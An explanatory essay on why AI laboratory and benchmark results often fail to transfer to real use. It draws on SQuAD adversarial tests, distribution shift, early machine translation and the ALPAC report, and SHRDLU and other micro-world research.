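# From laboratory to real world: why AI results have often failed to transfer

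## What changes between the laboratory and the world

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have often done well in tests but then performed badly or gone unused in practice. This happened to machine translation in the 1950s and 1960s, when AI research was new, and has since happened to medical advice programs, driverless cars, diagnostic software and language models.

A *laboratory result* is a system's performance under conditions that researchers chose, such as a demonstration, a benchmark or a test on stored records. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems. The *field* is the setting where people use a system and its errors have consequences. *Transfer* means that a laboratory result still holds in the field. Some results do transfer, and those cases also need explaining.

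### One added sentence

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading-comprehension benchmark from 2016. It has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. Researchers score systems on exact match and F1. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the system's answer that are also in the reference answer) and recall (the share of words in the reference answer that the system gave).

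In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human exact-match score on a reading test. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported scores of 82.44 for Alibaba, 82.650 for Microsoft and 82.304 for people. *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, contrasts those headlines with an experiment by the Stanford researchers Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added one irrelevant sentence to each passage. This lowered AI systems' scores, while people did about as well as before.

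The article has the order of events wrong. Jia and Liang (2017) published their experiment, in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, six months before the headlines. The best system then had an F1 of 84.7, against 91.2 for people, so none of the sixteen systems they tested had beaten the human score. That score was also easier to beat because it came from a single person's answers. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, think it probably underestimates human performance. Systems passed the human F1 score in September 2018, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

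The contrast still holds after the correction. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) ran the same test on systems that had passed the human F1 score. Adding one sentence lowered the F1 score of BERT-Large, a 2018 language model, from 92.7 to 71.1, and that of XLNet, a 2019 model, from 95.1 to 83.5. The score of Jia and Liang's human readers had dropped from 92.6 to 89.2.

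To create the added sentences, a program took the question, swapped its nouns and adjectives for opposites and its names and numbers for similar ones, invented an answer of the right type, and turned the result into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. One passage described John Elway winning Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". A system that had correctly named Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII now answered Jeff Dean. In a harsher version of the test, which used the worst of up to five sentences, 96.6% of the four main systems' wrong answers came from the added sentence. The systems had been matching words, which usually works on ordinary SQuAD questions.

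Retraining did not fix much. Retraining one system on passages with added sentences raised its score on the harsher test from 34.8 to 70.4. But when Jia and Liang put the added sentence at the start of the passage instead of the end and used different fake answers, the retrained system scored only 39.2.

Ordinary text doesn't contain planted decoy sentences like the one about Jeff Dean, so that test is also a laboratory condition. A second experiment by Miller and colleagues is closer to real use. They followed SQuAD's original procedure to write new questions about new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews, then ran more than 100 existing systems on them. The systems' scores dropped little on the new Wikipedia questions, which rules out the suspicion that years of competition had tuned them to one particular set of questions. Scores fell further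 when the source of the text changed, with average F1 dropping by 3.8 points for the newspaper, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon. Human scores dropped by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points. A difference like this between the cases a system was built or tested on and the cases it handles in use is called *distribution shift*.

### An average over a mix of cases

A test score is an average, and an average belongs to a particular mix of cases as much as to the system. Write $P$ for the distribution from which cases come, $x$ for a case, $y$ for its right answer and $f$ for the system. Let the loss $\ell$ be 1 when the system is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error is

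$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

If the cases fall into groups, where group $g$ makes up a share $q_g$ of the total and the system has error rate $e_g$ on it, the same quantity is

$$R_P(f) = \sum_g q_g\, e_g .$$

A system might be right on 99% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. If 5% of cases in the laboratory are hard, its error rate there is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295, and the researchers report about 97% accuracy. If 40% of cases in the field are hard, the same system's error rate is 0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.166, more than five times as high, and its accuracy is about 83%.

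The laboratory figure also barely reflects how the system performed on the hard cases. If the system had got all of them wrong, its laboratory accuracy would have been only three points lower, at about 94%.

These numbers are invented, but Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, got nearly the same ones with photographs. They pasted pictures of waterbirds and landbirds onto backgrounds of water or land, mostly matching bird to background. Of 4,795 training pictures, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier reached 97.3% average accuracy on new pictures, but 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had used the background as a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the data but has no connection with the task. By training for the worst group instead of the average,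 and stopping early, Sagawa and colleagues raised the worst figure to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell by about four points. They could do this because they had labelled the groups in advance, but in the field, nobody has thought to label the group on which a model often does badly.

Reweighting known groups does not explain every drop, either. Miller and colleagues sorted SQuAD's questions by type of answer (people, places, numbers and so on), measured each system's score on each type, and calculated how much the mix of types on Reddit should lower the scores. They predicted a drop of two or three points, but the systems lost 14. Sorting by sentence structure or by the kind of reasoning a question needs did no better. So the error rates $e_g$ can change as well as the shares $q_g$, because a question about a Reddit post differs somewhat from a question of the same type about an encyclopaedia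 article, in a way that Miller and colleagues could not identify.

### Users, outcomes and the cost of an error

Four things can change between the laboratory and the field: the cases the system handles, the people who use it, the outcome that counts, and the consequences of a rare error.

The crowdworkers who wrote the questions for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, had the paragraph in front of them and knew it contained the answer. Someone who consults a reading system at work has usually not read the document, and may ask about something it never mentions. Rajpurkar and colleagues tested for this by adding 53,775 questions that sound reasonable but have no answer in the paragraph. A type of system that scored 85.8 on the old benchmark scored 66.3 on the new one, even after training on questions of the new kind. On the new benchmark, a system that never gave an answer would have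 scored 48.9, and people scored 89.5. Users also decide when to consult a system, how to phrase the request and whether to believe the reply, all of which a benchmark either fixes in advance or leaves out.

The measure of success also changes. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, told Stanford HAI that automated test scores are "indirect proxies" for what developers hope to achieve, which is to let people do more than they otherwise could. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method in which industry experts fill in a worksheet before anyone designs a test. They record who will use the system, who else it will affect, what outcome they intend, what good and bad effects they expect, and how they will measure them. One of the paper's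 banking examples is an assistant for call-centre staff. A benchmark could score such an assistant on the share of questions it answers correctly, but the bank presumably wants to know whether customers get their problems solved.

Accuracy also counts every error the same, although errors in real use are seldom equally serious. If $c_g$ measures how serious an error in group $g$ is, the quantity that matters is $\sum_g q_g e_g c_g$. In the laboratory mix above, with 5% hard cases, if a mistake on a hard case is fifty times as serious as one on an easy case, hard cases account for about 99% of this total, and they alone can make a system with good average accuracy unusable.

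Irrelevant text still produces errors of this kind, though they are harder to see in the average scores of the newest models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put long strings of made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks and asked each question twenty times with the nonsense and twenty times without it. The average accuracy of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, moved by at most 0.9 percentage points on any of the four, which would have counted as solving the problem by the standard of 2017. The average moved so little because the nonsense made some questions harder and others easier, and the changes largely cancelled out. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.5 lost between 4 and 12 points, depending on the benchmark. The older GPT-5.4 lost 26 points on the worst-affected tenth of one set of multiple-choice questions, where its average fell by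 only 2. There was almost no correlation between models in which questions were affected, so a developer could not identify the vulnerable questions by studying the questions alone.

These figures come from models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and more reasoning reduced the effect without removing it. Distracting text may do more harm when it looks relevant than when it is nonsense. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that distractors still easily confuse language models, including ones built to reason at length. A few flipped answers hardly matter to someone asking trivia questions, but an *agent*, a language model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task, may delete a file because of one.

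### Worse than measured, or no help

People use "failure in the field" to describe two different problems. The first is that a system performs worse than it did in the laboratory. For example, the call-centre assistant might answer 90% of questions correctly in testing but only 70% in the call centre, because customers ring about matters the test never covered. The second is that a system performs as well as it did in the laboratory but is still no use. The assistant might keep its 90%, but the staff look up every answer themselves anyway and calls take as long as before. Better training data might fix the first problem but not the second, which lies in how the staff work.

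Different kinds of study detect different changes between the laboratory and the world. *External validation* means testing a finished model on data from a place or time that played no part in building it. It can show that accuracy drops when the cases change, but if the data are stored records, it cannot show how people use the system. A *prospective study* follows a system on new cases as they arrive, so it can also detect missing information, unusual requests and staff who ignore the output. It cannot show what would have happened without the system. To estimate that, researchers run a *randomised trial*, in which they assign people or tasks by chance to use the system or not, and compare the outcomes. Even a good trial provides little information about rare errors. If a system makes a catastrophic mistake once in 10,000 cases, a trial with 1,000 cases will most likely include none.

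### Why researchers simplify

Researchers test on tidy data partly for practical reasons. Choong and colleagues note that research projects often begin with toy scenarios, to show that an idea works before anyone commits much money. In banking, medicine and other areas with sensitive records, developers may be unable to get enough real data, so they train and test on a cleaned-up substitute. Choong and colleagues conjecture that this lack of realism accounts for at least part of the gap between research results and performance in use.

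The better reason for testing in artificial conditions is that researchers can control them, which makes it easier to tell what caused a result. People score about 10 points lower on a rival reading benchmark, NewsQA, than on SQuAD, so when a system does worse on NewsQA it is hard to tell whether the system is brittle or the questions are harder. Miller and colleagues could attribute the drops in score they found to the text itself only because they had kept everything else the same, including the instructions, the pay and the length of the passages. Zhang and colleagues chose meaningless words for the same reason, though they knew that no real document looks like that. Micro-worlds, the toy domains of early AI in which a program could know everything relevant, took the same approach much further.

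Simplified tests can still be a decent guide to which systems are better. Among the systems Miller and colleagues tested, those that scored higher on SQuAD generally scored higher on every new source of text, and each extra point on SQuAD corresponded to roughly one extra point there. But SQuAD was a poor guide to how well any system would do. XLNet, which ranked first on SQuAD and fifth on the Amazon reviews, fell from 95.1 to 81.7. Much of the trouble starts when people use a score that is mainly good for ranking systems to predict how well one will perform.

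The eight cases or groups of cases that follow, from 1954 to 2026, are included because they are well documented, so they cannot show how often results fail to transfer. Many other cases leave no public record. Choong and colleagues remark that the most compelling failures in use tend to come up in panel discussions among practitioners and never reach a journal.

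## Machine translation, 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, a computer at IBM's headquarters in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. It was the first public demonstration of machine translation, and the *New York Times* reported it on the front page the next day. Most people had never heard of a computer doing anything except arithmetic. Hutchins reconstructs how the program worked, sentence by sentence, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*.

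### The demonstration

Leon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, organised the project with IBM. He had set up simultaneous interpretation at the Nuremberg trials, though many people had expected it to fail. In 1952 he went to the first conference on machine translation as a sceptic and left thinking that a small working experiment would achieve more than further theory. Paul Garvin, a Georgetown linguist, wrote the dictionary and the rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them. An operator who knew no Russian punched the sentences onto cards, and the machine printed lines such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

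The dictionary had 250 items (whole words, stems or endings), each with at most two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between equivalents or swap the order of neighbouring words. Each item had up to three numerical codes. The first determined which rule the program applied to that item, and the program checked the other two when applying rules triggered by neighbouring words.

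The phrase *nauka o* ("science of") is an example. The entry for the preposition *o* listed two meanings, "about" first and "of" second, and had the rule code 141. The entry for *nauka* had the signal 242.

1. The program reached *o*, found 141 and applied the matching rule.
2. Under that rule, it checked the previous word for the signal 241 or 242.
3. 241 meant "print the first equivalent", and 242 meant "print the second".
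4. *Nauka* had 242, so the program printed "of" and left the word order alone.

Garvin used the same rule for the verb *yavlyayetsya*, which the dictionary translated as either "appears" or "constitutes". He gave "Vladimir" the code 241, which produced "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning". He gave the word for "law" the code 242, which produced "Penal law constitutes an important section of legislation". With these codes, a Russian sentence saying that Vladimir was an important factor would have come out as "Vladimir appears an important factor". In what Hutchins calls "a bit of trickery", the program chose the verb in a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds by checking the nearest word, "compounds", although the subject was "science".

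IBM spoke of more than sixty sentences. Hutchins has collected 65 from three sources, a few of them near-duplicates. Sorted by verb, they show how little variety there was:

| Verb | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| prepare | 15 | TNT is prepared out of coal |
| determine | 13 | The price of wheat is determined by the market |
| obtain | 11 | They obtain copper out of ore |
| produce | 8 | They produce starch out of potatoes |
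| construct | 4 | Houses are constructed out of brick |
| all others | 14 | Vladimir gets (a) large salary |

Four verbs account for 47 of the 65 sentences. Michael Zarechnak, who later worked on translation at Georgetown, pointed out that the sentences included no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Their English translations also needed very few articles. Russian has no word for "a" or "the", so deciding where to put them is hard for any program that translates from it.

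The demonstration was still real, in that the program ran and applied its rules. Garvin claimed it could translate any sentence within its narrow specifications, provided the words were in the dictionary. Hutchins accepts this for the chemistry sentences. With an entry for zinc, for example, the program could presumably have handled "They obtain zinc out of ore". But the sentences on general subjects worked only because Garvin had written dictionary entries to fit them. Most newspapers quoted these sentences because their readers could judge them.

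### Forecasts and cautions

Dostert said that it was not yet possible to put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he thought that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machine translation might well be achieved in important areas of several languages. He told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. That is eighty times the demonstration's vocabulary but only about seventeen times its number of rules, so he was assuming that most new words would fit the existing rules. The experiment provided no evidence for this, because Garvin had chosen the words and rules together.

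Some people urged caution at the time too. Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. IBM said in its press release that even this small piece of two languages took two and a half times as many instructions as simulating the flight of a guided missile, but very few reporters repeated that. A week later, an editorial in the *Christian Science Monitor* pointed out that a language has several hundred thousand words. Jacob Ornstein warned in *Science* in 1955 that the publicity had made the problem look largely solved when it was not. Other researchers in the field disliked seeing an incomplete system announced through the newspapers.

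The demonstration succeeded in raising money. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years, and later nearly $1.5 million more. The new team of more than twenty researchers studied the 1954 codes for a few months and then abandoned them. The codes recorded which translation a neighbouring word should trigger, but not whether a word was a noun or a verb, so the researchers had no grammar to extend.

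A system's small size did not by itself prevent it from being extended to new subjects. News of the demonstration encouraged Soviet researchers to start their own work, and by 1956 a Moscow institute had a prototype with only 952 English words. Its dictionary did record grammatical classes, and Hutchins judges that this made the prototype easy to extend.

### "The box was in the pen"

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician, was the field's first professional and its best-known critic. He took up a post at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951 to study machine translation, and in 1958 he toured most of the American research groups. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he estimated that the field had grown from about three full-time workers in 1952 to more than 200, and was spending about $3 million a year.

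Bar-Hillel was especially doubtful about a Georgetown group under Ariadne Lukjanow, which claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation of Russian chemistry texts. At a recent demonstration, the group had mostly translated material it had already analysed. The output for a text it had only partly prepared was sometimes ungrammatical and contained one or two serious errors. Bar-Hillel did not attend and relied on someone who had compared the output with the Russian. He proposed that an outside agency choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the machine's translations with those of a qualified translator, which is close to what researchers now call external validation. Lukjanow later left Georgetown, and in 1961 her new group showed excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in England but refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins regards this as a clear case of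 deception, and perhaps the only one.

Bar-Hillel also thought he could show that the goal itself was out of reach. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the survey (Bar-Hillel, 1960), contains the argument. In its example, a small boy called John is looking for his toy box and finds it. The text continues, "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing instrument and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could do so.

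Most of Bar-Hillel's colleagues expected to solve such problems with more context. In a 1949 memorandum that started much of the research, the mathematician Warren Weaver had argued that an ambiguous word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true for the text's intended readers but not for a computer. Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. The story doesn't mention these sizes, and a whole book about John probably wouldn't either, because writers leave out what their readers already know.

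Word association does not resolve the ambiguity of "pen". A program might translate "pen" into French as *plume*, a writing pen, whenever "inkstand" is nearby. That works for "The pen was in the inkstand" but not for "The inkstand was in the pen", where "pen" means an enclosure.

When Bar-Hillel put this to colleagues, they first asked why one could not simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopaedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts that people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal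 for getting it to make them when a person would.

This last step is too weak to support his conclusion. Nobody had a proposal in 1960, which is a good reason to expect no success soon. But the main survey calls high-quality automatic translation unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". The example of the chairs shows only that nobody could write down all the facts one by one, not that such translation is impossible.

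Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how common such sentences were and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he thought it was enough that they sometimes occur. Because nobody knows in advance where they will appear, a translation service that promises human quality needs a *post-editor*, a person who corrects the machine's output.

So he wanted the field to continue, but to aim at a partnership between machine and post-editor, which he thought could soon become commercial. He thought the machine should offer alternatives when it could not determine the right translation. He considered it dangerous to print the most frequent translation instead and produce smooth text that was right "95%" of the time, because smooth text gives the reader few clues to which sentences are wrong.

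### The 80% fallacy

Bar-Hillel also tried to explain why people who had made real progress kept underestimating what was left. Take a Russian sentence of $n$ words in which word $i$ has $r_i$ possible English renderings. Ignoring word order, the number of possible translations is

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i .$$

He supposed that the words in a twenty-word sentence have two renderings each on average, and that seven or eight of them have only one. He estimated that this gives a few tens of thousands of combinations. If a program chooses one rendering for each of sixteen words and leaves four with three renderings each, $3^4 = 81$ combinations remain.

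The program has eliminated well over 99% of the possible translations, but four words in twenty are still ambiguous, and they are the ones the easy methods could not settle. Bar-Hillel estimated that no method of the time could get an average sentence from a scientific article below five or six ambiguous words without seriously endangering the quality of the translation.

Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a phrase he took from William Bull, Charles Africa and Daniel Teichroew, who had described a similar mistake in a 1955 chapter on the problems of defining a word. Someone who has done 80% of a job tends to assume that the remaining 20% will take a quarter of the effort already spent. Bar-Hillel thought it would take many times that effort, and that the last few per cent could never be done. The mistake is related to the "first-step fallacy", the belief that an early success must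 lie on a continuous path to the final goal.

His numbers are guesses, which he said he was stating "rather dogmatically". The arithmetic still explains how a researcher could sincerely report enormous progress while the translations remained poor.

### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US government had been paying for machine translation for about ten years. The three agencies that funded it (the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA) asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

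ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no machine had produced useful translations of general scientific writing without a human translator or editor, and that there was no immediate prospect of this happening. When Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to resort to post-editing. The post-edited translation took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

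ALPAC also cited a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested how well people could read the same Russian documents in three English versions: a human translation, the raw output of the US Air Force's system, and that output after post-editing. The figures below show how much worse readers of the two machine versions did than readers of the human translation.

| Text | Version | Less accurate | Slower | Lower comprehension |
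|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics | post-edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences | raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences | post-edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Even raw machine output was usable, if unpleasant, and post-editing removed most of the inaccuracy, but readers could get better translations for less. The Air Force's post-edited translations took 109 days on average and cost $36 per thousand Russian words, against $33 from outside contractors. A government translation service charged $16 per thousand English words and guaranteed fifty pages in fifteen days. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. ALPAC saw no reason to spend large sums on mechanising such a small and badly paid trade.

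The committee then printed samples from four recent systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology, and invited readers to compare them with sentences from the 1954 system. The older sentences, such as "They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine", are clear. The laboratory animals include "dogs, mice, KRYSY, the maritime piglets" in the output of the system Georgetown had installed at a European research centre in Italy. The system's dictionary lacked *krysy*, the Russian word for rats, and the maritime piglets are guinea pigs, whose Russian name literally means "little sea pigs".

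ALPAC still supported some work with computers and language. It was impressed by a German military translation agency whose computer printed a list of the technical terms in each document with their German equivalents. In a small test, translators without such a list took 66% more time on average, and those with one made a third fewer errors. The committee also recommended funding linguistics as a science. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 to $3 million a year, partly on large-scale work because experiments with "miniature models of language" had "proved seriously deceptive".

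### Objections, and the effect on funding

Hutchins (1996) gives the fullest criticism in *ALPAC*, and thinks the committee was right about the poor quality of the output but asked too narrow a question. It considered only the translation of Russian for American scientists and government agencies. English was already the main language of science, so these readers needed translation less than almost anyone else. A company selling in several countries, or a government with several official languages, might have reached a different answer.

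Hutchins also considers the comparison with 1954 unfair, because it set a system built for a few dozen sentences against four general systems, two of them still experimental, working on a text they had not been prepared for. That makes it a poor measure of progress. But ALPAC described the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected, text" and called the early results deceptively encouraging, so it can hardly have mistaken them for a general system's normal output. The comparison still shows how poorly the 1954 result predicted the performance of general systems.

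Some of the committee's other evidence was less one-sided than its conclusions. It had 22 translators try post-editing. Eight found it harder than translating, eight easier and six about the same, but the only translator quoted at length in the report's main text disliked it. The widely repeated figure of $20 million spent on machine translation included computer equipment and other research, and Hutchins puts the true figure nearer $12 or $13 million.

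The committee also gave little weight to readers who would accept rough text if it came quickly. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, between 16 and 20 scientists had regularly used unedited translations from Georgetown's system over two years. The laboratory's François Kertesz said they were satisfied, although nobody was "raving about the grammatical beauty". Machine translation cost no less than human translation, but it was much faster. The system did transfer to practical use here, though only for a small group whose specialist knowledge of the subject helped them follow the text.

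According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years and convinced other scientists that machine translation had failed. The report was not the only cause, since projects at the University of Washington, the University of Michigan and Harvard had already ended by 1964, and Georgetown had received no funding after 1963. A few other projects continued into the 1970s, and work went on in Europe and Japan.

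### What happened later

When machine translation revived, it relied on statistics, despite Bar-Hillel's warning that researchers overrated them and that a machine should never choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM largely gave up writing rules by hand. Their program used the Canadian parliament's English and French records to estimate how likely each word in one language was to correspond to each word in the other. Neural translation, which Google adopted for its public service in 2016, replaced these separate estimates with a single network trained on pairs of translated sentences.

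In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft claimed that their system matched professional translators. Bilingual people scored individual sentences from news articles, and their scores showed no significant difference between the system and the human translations. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the human and machine translations of the same material, both as single sentences and as whole articles. The translators had no clear preference on accuracy for single sentences, but they preferred the human translations of whole articles. The original test could not have detected errors that are invisible in a single sentence, such as translating the same name in two different ways.

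Evaluators have since made their tests harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task: Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports on the 2025 round of the field's main annual competition, which used whole documents and deliberately selected difficult texts. The competition's results are still laboratory results, but the problem has changed a good deal since ALPAC's committee found guinea pigs translated as piglets.

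"The box was in the pen" is no longer much of a test, because textbooks have explained it so often that a modern language model will have seen the answer. A better test is a set of puzzles called Winograd schemas, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In a typical example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the question is what "it" refers to. A translator working into French has to know, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* is feminine. As with the pen, the answer depends on knowing how objects of different sizes fit together. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2023) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that by 2019 several systems built on language models and trained further on such puzzles were more than 90% accurate, but they doubt that this amounts to common sense.

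Bar-Hillel's claim that supplying the knowledge was hopeless turned out to be wrong. He assumed that people would have to write it down as facts, together with a scheme for drawing inferences from them. Neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text later learned enough about boxes, pens and suitcases to resolve most such cases, without anyone compiling the encyclopaedia. He came close to seeing this himself when he wrote, in a passage of the survey about MIT's research, that only machines able to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could consistently produce high-quality translations.

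Bar-Hillel's claim that the surrounding passage is not enough has held up better. Weaver hoped to find a word's meaning in the text around it, but modern systems also depend on what they learned from vast amounts of other text. Bar-Hillel's warning about smooth output applies more to these systems than to any he saw. A reader in 1964 could tell that "maritime piglets" was a mistake, but a neural system's errors are harder to spot because they are usually in fluent English.

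## Blocks worlds and the Lighthill report, 1968 to 1974

Between 1968 and 1970, Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote a program called SHRDLU that could discuss a table of toy blocks in typed English and move the blocks with a robot arm on request. The blocks, the table and the arm existed only inside the computer, which drew them on a screen.

Winograd (1973) had the failure of machine translation in mind when he argued that programs could not produce even moderately acceptable translations by rearranging words and grammatical structures, because translation requires attention to meaning. He also complained that programs that did try to handle meaning dealt almost entirely with single sentences, which is not how people use language. To write a program that could follow a whole conversation, he chose a subject small enough to describe completely.

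### Micro-worlds

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, had made studying such subjects a research strategy. In *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971), they explained it with a story about an engineer analysing a physical system. He starts by pretending that its parts are perfectly rigid and that there is no friction. From his equations he gets the absurd result that the system offers infinite resistance to disturbance at a certain frequency. But he has seen this kind of result before, and knows it means that the real system has a resonance near that frequency. So he builds a slightly more realistic model, which includes damping, and uses it only near that frequency.

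Minsky and Papert called each of these models a *micro-world* and wrote that almost every statement in one "would be literally false if asserted about the real world". They planned to build a collection of micro-worlds and eventually to "knit them together". They thought the central problem was how to use such models inside larger systems without being misled by what is false in them.

The engineer avoids being misled because he knows what sort of nonsense the rigid model produces and at which frequencies the better model's errors are harmless, and neither model contains this knowledge. A program that has only a model of toy blocks contains no comparable information about where that model stops being true.

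Minsky and Papert acknowledged that each of their programs did one kind of thing and usually needed major redesign to do another. They thought the common sense a person needs to get to the airport or change a tyre could fill a small book. A system might eventually know enough to learn new subjects easily, but they thought it unreasonable to expect this until it had the breadth of knowledge that a child acquires in elementary school.

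Minsky and Papert were more confident about their methods. Patrick Winston, an MIT student, had written a program that learned concepts such as "arch" and "column" from examples made of blocks. Minsky and Papert could not imagine anyone believing that these ideas were useful only for visual or mechanical structures. Yet the program learned "column" from a planned sequence of six scenes, and they admitted that examples in the wrong order could put it irreparably off track. They defended their general approach by arguing that a new science does best by understanding a few particular problems very thoroughly. That is a good reason to start with blocks, but it does not show that methods that work on blocks will work on anything else.

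### How SHRDLU handled a command

The dialogue that made SHRDLU famous begins with the instruction "Pick up a big red block". The program first had to move a green cube off the block, according to *SHRDLU the Robot*, a teaching page that reprints part of the dialogue.

SHRDLU first parsed the sentence, using a grammar that describes each phrase by the job it does. Winograd had based this grammar on the work of the linguist Michael Halliday. The sentence starts with a verb and has no subject, so the parser classified it as a command. The dictionary listed "pick up" as a verb that needs an object, so the parser looked for a noun phrase and found "a big red block".

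Other routines turned that phrase into three conditions: the object had to be a block, it had to be red, and it had to be big. The word "a" meant that any such object would do. When Winograd next asked the program to grasp "the pyramid", it replied that it didn't understand which pyramid he meant, because there were several. Interpreting words this way was much easier than in ordinary English because "block" could only mean a toy block in SHRDLU's world, not a city block or a block of ice. Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen would also have caused no trouble in a world where "pen" could only mean a playpen.

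SHRDLU could also use what was on the table to interpret ambiguous sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that a pyramid now on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto a block already in the box. SHRDLU checked whether any blue pyramid was on a block, found none, and chose the second reading. This worked because it had a complete and correct list of what was on the table. In a warehouse, both the person giving the order and the computer may be wrong about where things are.

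SHRDLU planned the action by working backwards from the goal. To pick up the red block, the hand had to grasp it. The hand could grasp the block only if its top was clear, so the program first had to find an empty space for the green cube on top. It then moved the cube, picked up the block and printed "OK". The simulated arm never slipped, and nothing moved unless the program moved it, so the program's list of positions stayed correct without any need to observe the scene.

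SHRDLU also recorded which goal each action served. When Winograd asked why it had picked up the green pyramid, it answered that it had done so to get rid of the pyramid. Each time he asked why again, it gave the next goal up, until it reached his original request and replied "because you asked me to". These answers impressed people, and they accurately described how the program had chosen its actions. They were also easy to produce, because every reason for doing anything on that table was a goal in the program's record.

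### The published dialogue

In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, an interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd (1991) said that he had prepared the dialogue very carefully, "line by line". The program would probably answer a typed question that was reasonably close to one in the dialogue, in both form and content. But nobody had tried to make it work well enough for another person to sit down and use it to move blocks around. "Pressure was for something you could demo," he said, and he compared some of the field's demonstrations to Potemkin villages, with not enough behind the front to make them work more generally.

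Winograd was speaking some twenty years later, when he had left AI to study how people interact with computers, as *An Interview with Terry A. Winograd* recounts. He may therefore have been harder on the program than he would have been in 1970. SHRDLU was much more general than the system IBM and Georgetown showed in 1954. It had a real grammar, it could make inferences, and Winograd could teach it a new word, such as "steeple", in the middle of a conversation. But the dialogue doesn't show what share of a stranger's sentences it could have handled, even about blocks.

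### Shakey

Meanwhile, a team at the Stanford Research Institute in California was building Shakey, a wheeled robot with a television camera and a range finder. Shakey had to deal with real objects, and it could work out how to push a box from one room to another. To make this possible, the team built rooms for it with plain walls and a few large boxes and wedges that the camera could pick out. This simplified the robot's physical surroundings, much as Winograd had simplified the world in software. Even then, the robot was slow and could not have handled a furnished office.

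### Combinatorial explosion

A larger world also makes it harder to search for a plan. Suppose a program needs a sequence of $d$ actions and has $b$ choices at each step. The number of possible sequences is

$$N = b^d .$$

With 10 choices at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step sequences and $10^{15}$ possible fifteen-step sequences. A computer that checks a million sequences a second would take a tenth of a second to check all the five-step sequences and about 32 years to check all the fifteen-step ones. A computer a thousand times as fast could search plans only three steps longer in the same time, because $10^3 = 1{,}000$.

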